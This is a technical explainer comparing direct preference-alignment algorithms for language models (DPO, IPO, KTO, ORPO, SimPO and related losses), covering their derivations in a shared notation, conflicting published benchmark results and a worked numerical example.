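# Comparing direct alignment algorithms: DPO, IPO, KTO and their variants under shared conditions

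## What direct alignment algorithms are and why their published results conflict

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on preferences, meaning records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another AI system judged better. Each algorithm does this by minimising a single loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model fits the data. Earlier methods also needed a separate reward model and a stage of reinforcement learning. The best-known direct alignment algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

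Researchers have since published dozens of variants that each change part of the DPO loss, usually with experiments in which the new variant performs best. These experiments rarely use the same model, dataset, tuning budget and test. When two of them overlap, they can rank the same algorithms in opposite orders.

### Preference training before DPO

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on large amounts of text makes a model fluent but doesn't make it a good assistant. Before DPO, the standard way to make it one was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages.

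Alignment begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good responses and train the model to imitate them by raising the log-probability of each one. The resulting SFT model usually answers questions in roughly the right manner, but its training included no examples of responses to avoid.

The next stage turns comparisons into a score. The SFT model writes two responses to a prompt, and a labeller marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair. Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, but they are relative, and a training algorithm needs numbers. Most work bridges the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another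 depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this property. Developers then train a reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible under this formula. The reward model is typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

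In the last stage the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The usual choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A reward model is only accurate on text like the text it was trained on, so a policy that chases its scores without restraint can drift to responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

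$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized. The procedure works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because it involves several large models and the policy must keep generating new responses throughout training.

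### How DPO removes the last two stages

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the penalised objective has an exact solution, and that rearranging this solution makes it possible to train the policy directly on preference pairs. The argument has three steps.

Step one finds the optimal policy in closed form. For any reward function $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

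The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns the problem into minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy being trained, only the KL term matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Nobody can use the formula for $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

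Step two solves the same equation for the reward instead. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

so the reward that a policy is optimal for can be read off the policy's own probabilities, apart from the awkward constant.

Step three substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards counts there, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can calculate. Now replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Let $h(y)$ stand for a response's log-ratio: its log-probability under the policy in training minus its log-probability under the reference policy. The DPO loss is then

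$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The log-ratio measures how much more, or less, probable the response has become since training began. Multiplied by $\beta$, it acts as the reward, and the margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of a chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1 and the loss on that pair falls to 0.31. The loss falls just as far if the chosen response's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, because the loss depends only on the margin.

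The gradient (the direction in which the loss moves the model's parameters) pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it weights pairs more heavily when the current policy ranks them wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate. Training needs only a dataset of pairs and the reference policy's log-probabilities for them, with no reward model or fresh samples.

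The equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, under the Bradley-Terry assumption. A single pass over a limited dataset may not reach that optimum, and two losses that share an optimum may update the model differently during training. Much of the room for variants comes from this difference between the theoretical optimum and what training does in practice.

Rafailov and colleagues' own tests favoured DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, and they had barely tuned $\beta$. Their evidence on dialogue was weaker because the PPO-trained model they obtained did no better than its base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

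### What the variants were made to fix

Four variants recur throughout the literature, and each began from a different complaint.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) to avoid DPO's overfitting when preferences look unanimous. If one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO's optimum gives the loser zero probability however large $\beta$ is. Small samples can look unanimous by chance. For example, a response that would win 80% of comparisons wins three out of three about half the time.

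Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to learn from plentiful verdicts of good or bad, because paired comparisons are scarce and costly. They based its loss function on prospect theory, the psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) to merge SFT and preference training into one stage with no reference policy. They had found that fine-tuning a small model on chosen responses alone also raised the probability of the rejected ones, so ORPO adds a penalty for rejected responses to the ordinary SFT loss.

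Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued in *SimPO* that DPO's training objective does not match how the model generates responses. DPO trains a log-ratio against the reference policy, but the model generates responses using only its own probabilities. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) uses this average log-probability as the reward and drops the reference policy.

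New variants keep appearing faster than researchers can compare them. *SimPO* already tested eight rival algorithms in 2024, and by March 2025 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) listed at least 229 works in its bibliography. That October, *A-IPO* (2025) added a term to DPO's reward that measures how closely a response matches the user's inferred intent. The same month, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proposed a variant called AuxDPO. In one of its tests, a synthetic problem with three possible responses and very uneven numbers of comparisons (5, 5 and 50), DPO, IPO and an older variant, DPOP, all ended with the responses in the wrong order, while AuxDPO kept the right one. When each pair had ten comparisons instead, DPO put the most probability on a different response.

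The methods' names have also begun to overlap. *IPO* (2025), subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier", describes a way to get preference labels from a language model's own likelihoods and use them as training data for DPO. It is unrelated to identity preference optimisation, which is also abbreviated IPO.

### Recurrent datasets and benchmarks

A few datasets supply most of the training data. UltraChat is a collection of machine-written conversations, and researchers mostly use a subset of 200,000 for SFT. UltraFeedback, the most common source of preference pairs, has about 60,000 prompts with responses from several models and ratings by GPT-4. Reddit TL;DR contains forum posts with summaries, plus human judgements of which of two summaries is better. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), common in the older papers, has 170,000 dialogues that each end in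 a human-labelled pair of responses.

Three of the usual benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of other models. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against its own. The win rate is the share of these comparisons the model wins, and a length-controlled version corrects statistically for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it uses 500 demanding, mostly technical prompts, compares answers with those of an older GPT-4, and has no length correction. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics word problems with known numerical answers, so it needs no judge.

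### Five papers, five set-ups

The table sets out how the inventors of DPO and of the four variants tested their own algorithms.

| Algorithm and source | Models | Preference data | Compared with | Tuning | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-2-large, Pythia-2.8B, GPT-J (6B) | Film reviews (IMDb), Reddit TL;DR, HH | PPO, best of N samples, SFT on chosen responses, two others | β 0.1, or 0.5 for TL;DR; a sweep on film reviews only | Sentiment score against KL; GPT-4 and human win rates |
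| IPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | None: toy problems with 2 to 4 options | Hand-made preferences | DPO | Several regularisation strengths | Probability given to each option |
| KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B–12B, Llama 7B–30B, Mistral 7B and others | HH mixed with two other sets; UltraFeedback | DPO, ORPO, a simplified PPO, two others | DPO's default learning rate for all methods in most tests | GPT-4 win rate against SFT targets; GSM8K and other ability tests |
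| ORPO, Hong and colleagues | OPT 125M–1.3B, Phi-2, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B | HH, UltraFeedback | SFT, PPO, DPO | DPO: β 0.1, three epochs; ORPO: up to ten epochs | AlpacaEval 1 and 2, MT-Bench, reward-model win rate |
| SimPO, Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 9B | UltraFeedback prompts | DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO, four others | Search for every method: 3 values of β for DPO, 12 β–margin settings for SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench; GSM8K and other ability tests |

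An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Almost no two rows are comparable. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test IPO on a language model and left that to future work. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO mainly with reinforcement learning, while the later rows use DPO as the baseline for new algorithms. Only Meng and colleagues tested all five algorithms side by side.

The results of Meng and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the earlier papers. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, IPO, KTO and ORPO each finished behind DPO in all four main set-ups (two model families, each starting either from a fresh SFT model or from a publicly released chat model). Meng and colleagues noted that many variants showed no advantage over standard DPO, and suggested that earlier researchers may have tuned their baselines too little. SimPO beat DPO in all four set-ups, for example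 by 21.5% to 15.1% on the Mistral SFT model. This comparison is more careful than the others in the table, but Meng and colleagues both designed SimPO and chose the search ranges, which gave SimPO four times as many method-specific settings as DPO.

ORPO's results against DPO show how much the experimental set-up can matter. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with Phi-2, a model of 2.7 billion parameters, ORPO won 6.35% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and DPO won 0.78%. When they trained Llama-2 with SFT and then DPO, they could not evaluate the resulting model's output. Meng and colleagues trained models with DPO without trouble, and DPO beat ORPO by 15.1% to 14.7% on the Mistral SFT model and by 40.3% to 28.5% on the Llama-3 chat model. The loss function alone is unlikely to explain both ORPO's eightfold lead on Phi-2 and its deficit in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

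Different models may not explain that reversal, because results also conflict when the setups are nearly the same. Ethayarajh et al. and Meng et al. both started with Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat, trained it on UltraFeedback preferences, and tested it on GSM8K. Ethayarajh et al.'s SFT model solved 39.0% of the problems. DPO raised that to 40.0% and KTO to 53.5%, while ORPO lowered it to 36.5%, the worst result of the three. Meng et al.'s SFT model solved 28.1%. DPO lowered that to 21.8%, while KTO raised it to 38.5% and ORPO to 42.2%, the best result of the nine algorithms they trained.

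KTO still led DPO after the move, which counts in its favour on this kind of problem. In conversation, however, DPO did better than KTO. Meng and colleagues measured length-controlled win rates of 15.1% for DPO and 13.1% for KTO on the same Mistral model. ORPO lost its lead when they started from Mistral's released chat model and used responses that model had written, scoring 36.9% on GSM8K compared with 40.3% for DPO.

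Apart from chance, several differences between the two laboratories' methods could explain why the order reversed. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed the model eight worked examples before each problem, while Meng and colleagues showed it five. The laboratories also used different optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates) and set learning rates differently. A reader cannot tell from the two papers alone which of these differences was responsible. Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded from their own results that the best loss depends on the setting.

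Controlled comparisons, in which one team trains many algorithms under a common protocol, have settled some of these disputes, but they also contradict one another. SimPO ranks near the top in one comparison and last in another, and IPO leads on one task but scores below the SFT model on another.

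## The loss functions in one notation

Each paper that introduces a direct alignment algorithm uses its own notation for the loss, and some symbols change meaning from one paper to the next. In a common notation, most of the losses can be split into a score for each response and a function that maps scores to the value minimised in training. Algorithms with very different motivations often share one of these two parts.

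### Scores and curves

DPO, IPO and KTO all score a response by its log-ratio $h$, the change in its log-probability since training began. Write $h_w$ for the chosen response's log-ratio, $h_l$ for the rejected one's, and $\rho = h_w - h_l$ for the raw margin, before $\beta$ scales it. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token instead,

$$a(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. ORPO starts from the same average, converts it back into a probability $p(y) = e^{a(y)}$ (the geometric mean of the token probabilities), and takes the log-odds $o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), a ranking method from the same year as DPO, uses the total log-probability $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with no reference policy and no division by length.

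The table also includes APO-Zero (anchored preference optimisation), in the form given in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026). The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses throughout.

| Algorithm | Loss | Training data | When the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$ | Pairs | Never, but it fades as the margin grows |
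| IPO | $\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Pairs | At $\rho = \frac{1}{2\beta}$; beyond that it reverses |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\ \delta - \ell_w + \ell_l) - \lambda\,\ell(y_{\text{ref}})$ | Pairs, plus responses to imitate | Ranking term: once $\ell_w$ leads by $\delta$. Imitation term: never in practice |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$ | Pairs | Never, but it fades once the scaled margin passes $\gamma$ |
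| ORPO | $-a_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | Pairs | Never in practice, because of the imitation term $-a_w$ |
| KTO | Good response: $\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h - z_0))\big]$. Bad response: $\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))\big]$ | Single responses labelled good or bad | Fades when $h$ is far from $z_0$ in either direction |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta h_w) + \sigma(\beta h_l)$ | Pairs | Fades when $h$ is far from zero in either direction |

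### One curve applied to the margin

DPO and IPO depend on the two responses only through $\rho$. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, built a whole family of losses on this observation. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big]$$

where $f$ is the link function. A logistic curve, $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$, gives DPO. A square, $f(z) = (z-1)^2$, gives IPO up to a change of scale, and a hinge, $f(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$, gives a version of SLiC that has a reference policy and no imitation term.

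The family comes from treating preference learning as binary classification. Each pair is one example, the sign of the margin is the model's prediction of which response won, and $f$ is a workable substitute for counting wrong predictions. The only other condition is that $f$ slopes downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin. Statisticians have studied many such functions, and Tang and colleagues list three that no alignment algorithm used at the time, including AdaBoost's exponential loss. AdaBoost is a classic method for combining weak classifiers.

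The gradient shows what the choice of curve controls. Since the reference policy is frozen, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\beta f'(\beta\rho)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the same for every loss in the family. While $f'$ is negative, a training step raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal weight, and the choice of $f$ affects only how strongly. DPO's slope has size 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.05 when the scaled margin reaches 3, and it never reaches zero. The hinge loss has a constant slope until $\beta\rho = 1$ and zero slope after that. The squared loss has a slope proportional to the margin's distance from its target, and the slope changes sign past the target, so training reduces a margin that overshoots.

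These differences matter most when annotators agree. Suppose that many people compare the same two responses and the model can fit their verdicts exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the three losses reach their minimum at these raw margins:

| Share preferring the chosen response | Logistic (DPO) | Square (IPO) | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 10 |
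| 100% | No limit | 5.0 | 10 or more |

DPO's optimal margin follows the log-odds of the vote, so the last few percentage points of agreement increase it more than all the others combined. IPO's is proportional to the size of the majority. The hinge loss has the same optimal margin for a narrow majority as for a large one. Most preference datasets record only one verdict per pair, so nearly every pair counts as unanimous and falls in the bottom row. DPO's margins then stay finite because training runs for a limited number of steps and all pairs share one set of parameters.

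Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO differently, from a general objective called ΨPO. It maximises the average of $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, where $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function of the probability that a response wins. Taking the log-odds as $\Psi$ recovers RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL term still constrains the policy however one-sided the preferences are. RLHF suffers less from the problem in practice, and they suggested that this is because a regularised reward model underfits unanimous data and so never assigns the infinite rewards that such data imply, whereas DPO has no reward model to underfit.

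The target of 5 follows from this objective. Suppose the comparison policy generates two responses equally often, and one always beats the other. Against a random opponent from that policy, which may be the same response, the better response wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The optimal raw margin is the difference between these win rates divided by $\tau$, or $\frac{1}{2\tau}$, where $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$ in the table of losses.

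Other papers scale IPO differently. Tang and colleagues write it as $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, which has its minimum at $\rho = 1/\beta$, twice the original target. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 10 instead of 5. A third version, $(\beta\rho - \frac{1}{2})^2$, keeps the original target but multiplies the loss by $\beta^2$, which is 0.01 when $\beta = 0.1$.

IPO's fixed target is measured from the reference policy, so its quadratic loss "discourages log-probability ratios between pairs of actions" from straying far from the reference policy's, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) puts it. If the reference policy strongly favours the wrong response, a small move away from it is not enough to correct the order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected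 response the higher probability exactly when the reference log-probability of the chosen response is lower than that of the rejected one by more than the target. Such gaps are common with long responses, whose total log-probabilities can easily differ by 100.

As with DPO, the margin alone doesn't determine the individual probabilities of the two responses. This limit applies to every link function, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points it out for IPO.

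### Dropping the reference policy

With a reference policy, every pair starts training at a margin of zero, however the SFT model ranked the two responses. SimPO, ORPO and the original SLiC use no reference policy, so they start from the SFT model's own ranking, and pairs it already ranks correctly initially get a weaker training signal.

Summed log-probabilities are awkward for comparing responses of different lengths, because every extra token lowers the total. Meng and colleagues argue that when the chosen response is longer, a loss on these totals forces the model to inflate the probability of long text to rank that response above the rejected one. SimPO therefore divides by length. When they removed the division, the model produced longer and worse responses. In SimPO's gradient, each response's contribution is divided by its number of tokens, so a token in a 100-token response counts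 twice as much as one in a 200-token response.

SimPO's target margin, $\gamma$, shifts the logistic curve sideways, unlike IPO's target. A pair whose scaled margin equals $\gamma$ still has a loss of 0.69 and half the maximum gradient with respect to the margin. Meng and colleagues found that generation quality rises and then falls as $\gamma$ increases, and that values between 0.5 and 1.5, with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5, worked well across their set-ups.

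Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, offered a different reading of $\gamma$. Imagine a policy whose average log-probability for the chosen response exceeds that for the rejected one by the same constant $c$ on every pair. Put this policy into DPO as the reference, with all log-ratios divided by length, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \beta c\big)$$

This is SimPO's loss with $\gamma = \beta c$. SimPO is therefore length-normalised DPO with an imagined reference policy that already ranks every training pair correctly, and training rewards the model for exceeding that policy's margin. The paper gives the policy's ratio of normalised probabilities as $e^{\gamma}$, but the ratio should be $e^{\gamma/\beta}$, which is the same only when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the imagined policy gives the chosen response a geometric-mean token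 probability $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times that of the rejected response.

No such policy need exist. If a prompt has three ranked responses and the dataset contains all three pairs, the best response would have to lead the middle one by $c$, the middle one would have to lead the worst by $c$, and the best would have to lead the worst by $c$ as well, though the first two gaps add up to $2c$. The reading is still useful because it suggests an intermediate algorithm. Zhao and colleagues mix the two references with a weight $\alpha$:

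$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \alpha\beta\,(a_w^{\text{ref}} - a_l^{\text{ref}}) - (1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)$$

Here $a^{\text{ref}}$ is a response's average log-probability under the SFT model. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha = 1$ gives length-normalised DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues note more simply that SimPO behaves as if its reference policy were uniform. A uniform policy gives every response the same average log-probability, which cancels from the margin and leaves $\gamma$ as a separate term.

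ORPO looks further from DPO because of its odds ratio, but the other algebraic result in *RainbowPO* removes most of the distance. ORPO's preference term satisfies

$$-\log\sigma(o_w - o_l) \;\le\; -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{a_w - a_l}{1 - p(y_l)}\right)$$

and the gap between the two sides shrinks with the square of $a_w - a_l$. The right-hand side is DPO with length normalisation, no reference policy, and $1/(1-p(y_l))$ in place of $\beta$. The reason is simple calculus. As a function of the average log-probability $a$, the log-odds curve bends upwards, and its slope at the rejected response is exactly $1/(1-p(y_l))$. A tangent line to such a curve lies below it everywhere and stays close to it near the point of contact. Zhao and colleagues prove the bound for pairs in which the chosen response has the higher average, but the tangent argument holds in either order.

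This effective $\beta$ is never below 1. It is 1.25 if the rejected response's typical token has probability 0.2, and 10 if that probability is 0.9, so ORPO pushes hardest against rejected responses whose tokens the model assigns high probability. The effective $\beta$ also changes during training. SimPO, published two months after ORPO, is close to the same preference term with a constant $\beta$ and a target margin, and Zhao and colleagues remark that researchers had overlooked the connection.

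ORPO differs from SimPO in its imitation term too. Gorbatovski and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term already contains a piece of the form $-a_w$, the same quantity that SFT minimises, so the loss counts imitation twice. They obtain this by comparing ORPO with ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\,a_w - \lambda\log\big(1 - p(y_l)\big)$$

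ORPO's loss equals ASFT's loss plus $\lambda\log\big[p(y_w)(1-p(y_l)) + p(y_l)(1-p(y_w))\big]$. This extra term is never positive, and it is the only one that involves both responses. ASFT's loss is therefore a sum of separate terms for each response.

### Scoring each response separately

KTO has no margin. Each training example is a prompt, one response, and a label of good or bad, and the two responses to a prompt never need to meet. For a good response the loss falls as its log-ratio rises above a reference point $z_0$. For a bad response the loss falls as the log-ratio drops below $z_0$:

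$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(h(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the model's own responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the model raises the log-ratio of good responses only by moving away from the reference policy in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. To improve the loss, the model has to raise what is specific to good responses.

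Measuring the KL divergence properly would mean generating fresh text at every step, which direct alignment algorithms exist to avoid. KTO estimates it from the training batch by pairing each prompt with the next prompt's response and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

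The last prompt in the batch is paired with the first response. If a batch's four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is their average, 1. If the average is negative, the estimate is zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues used mismatched pairs because annotators had often picked the matched responses for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unusually large. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Gradients do not flow through it, so it shifts the curve but is not itself optimized. After SFT on the same good responses, the estimate tends towards zero, and they suggest setting it to zero in that case to save computation.

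The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, $n_D$ and $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5. For example, if there is one good example for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. They advise a ratio below 1 when the main aim is to avoid bad output, as in reducing toxicity.

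The KTO paper also reports a test of whether the method benefits from paired data. Keeping only one response per prompt halved the training set but lowered Mistral 7B's GSM8K score by only 3.5 points, leaving it 10 points above DPO trained on full pairs. In another test, KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 90% of the good examples removed and the rest reweighted. These results show that KTO's data requirement is weaker than DPO's.

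KTO's gradient also has a different shape from DPO's. For a good response, its weight is proportional to $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ with $z = \beta(h - z_0)$, which peaks at $z = 0$ and approaches zero in both directions. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to examples the model gets very wrong, whereas DPO gives such pairs the most. KTO's weighting helps if those examples are mostly labelling errors and hurts if they are hard but correct, and Ethayarajh and colleagues mention both possibilities. When they replaced the S-shaped curve with one like DPO's, the GSM8K score fell by 11 points. Removing $z_0$ lowered it by 4 points, but this drop is less telling because changing $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 2 in the same experiment lowered the score by 10.5.

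Ethayarajh and colleagues' theoretical argument for KTO over DPO is a less fair comparison than it looks, because it compares DPO's optimum with the direction of a single KTO update. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about 58. If the reference policy made B more than 58 times as probable as A, B remains more probable at the optimum, even though most annotators prefer A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that a KTO update with equal weights always moves towards A. However, DPO's updates from the reference policy also move towards A until they reach the optimum.

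KTO's loss matches APO-Zero's, up to a constant, when the reference point $z_0$ is 0 and both weights are 1. Summed over the two halves of a preference pair, KTO's loss is then $1 - \sigma(\beta h_w) + \sigma(\beta h_l)$, and APO-Zero's is the same expression without the 1. The two losses match even though KTO grew out of prospect theory and APO-Zero has a different motivation. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves recommend setting $z_0 = 0$ in some circumstances.

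Two further pointwise losses give individual responses something closer to a stopping point. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) has the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta h_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta h_l)$$

The first two terms pull the chosen response's log-ratio in opposite directions and balance when $\beta h_w = \log 2$, or $h_w = 6.9$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The rejected response's log-ratio has no such limit. Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) adds two squared terms, $\big(h_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ and $\big(h_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, to an unscaled DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\rho)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, these terms pull the chosen response's log-ratio towards 5 and the rejected one's towards −5. Gorbatovski and colleagues class Cal-DPO as pointwise, though it contains a margin. They sort losses by whether they are pairwise or pointwise and by which score they use,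 and test which of the two matters more.

### One pair under every loss

In an example preference pair partway through training, the chosen response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120, up from −125 under the reference policy. The rejected response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −230, down from −228. The log-ratios are therefore 5 and −2, and the raw margin is 7. The policy's average log-probabilities per token are −1.20 for the chosen response and −1.15 for the rejected one.

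| Loss and settings | At the start | Now | Next step on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.40 | Widens the margin |
| IPO, $\beta = 0.1$, target 5 | 25 | 4 | Narrows the margin |
| IPO as $(\beta\rho - 1)^2$, target 10 | 1 | 0.09 | Widens the margin |
| Hinge on log-ratios, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.30 | Widens the margin |
| SLiC's original ranking term, $\delta = 1$ | 0 | 0 | None |
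| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.48 | 1.39 | Widens the margin per token |
| ORPO's preference term | 0.78 | 0.73 | Widens the gap in log-odds |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ now | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.40 and 0.43 | Raises the chosen response, lowers the rejected one |
| APO-Zero, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0 | −0.17 | Raises the chosen response, lowers the rejected one |

Whether the model ranks the pair correctly depends on the score used. The chosen response has a total log-probability 110 higher than the rejected one, but only because it is half as long, so SLiC's ranking term was satisfied before training started. Its average log-probability is lower. SimPO's scaled margin is therefore $2 \times (-1.20 + 1.15) = -0.1$, and subtracting the target leaves −1.1, which gives a loss of 1.39. The chosen response has the higher log-ratio, so the pair is ranked correctly under DPO. Meng and colleagues'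 count of misordered pairs showed that such differences between scores are common after DPO training.

The choice of convention can reverse the direction of training, as IPO's two rows show. Both use the square and set $\beta = 0.1$, but the next step undoes part of what the model has learned about this pair when the target is 5 and adds to it when the target is 10.

The tangent-line approximation is accurate for ORPO's row. The exact difference in log-odds is −0.0723. The approximation multiplies the difference in averages, −0.05, by $1/(1-0.317)$, which gives −0.0732, and the loss rounds to 0.73 either way. The table leaves out ORPO's imitation term. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, that term raises the chosen response's probability about 13 times as strongly as the preference term does.

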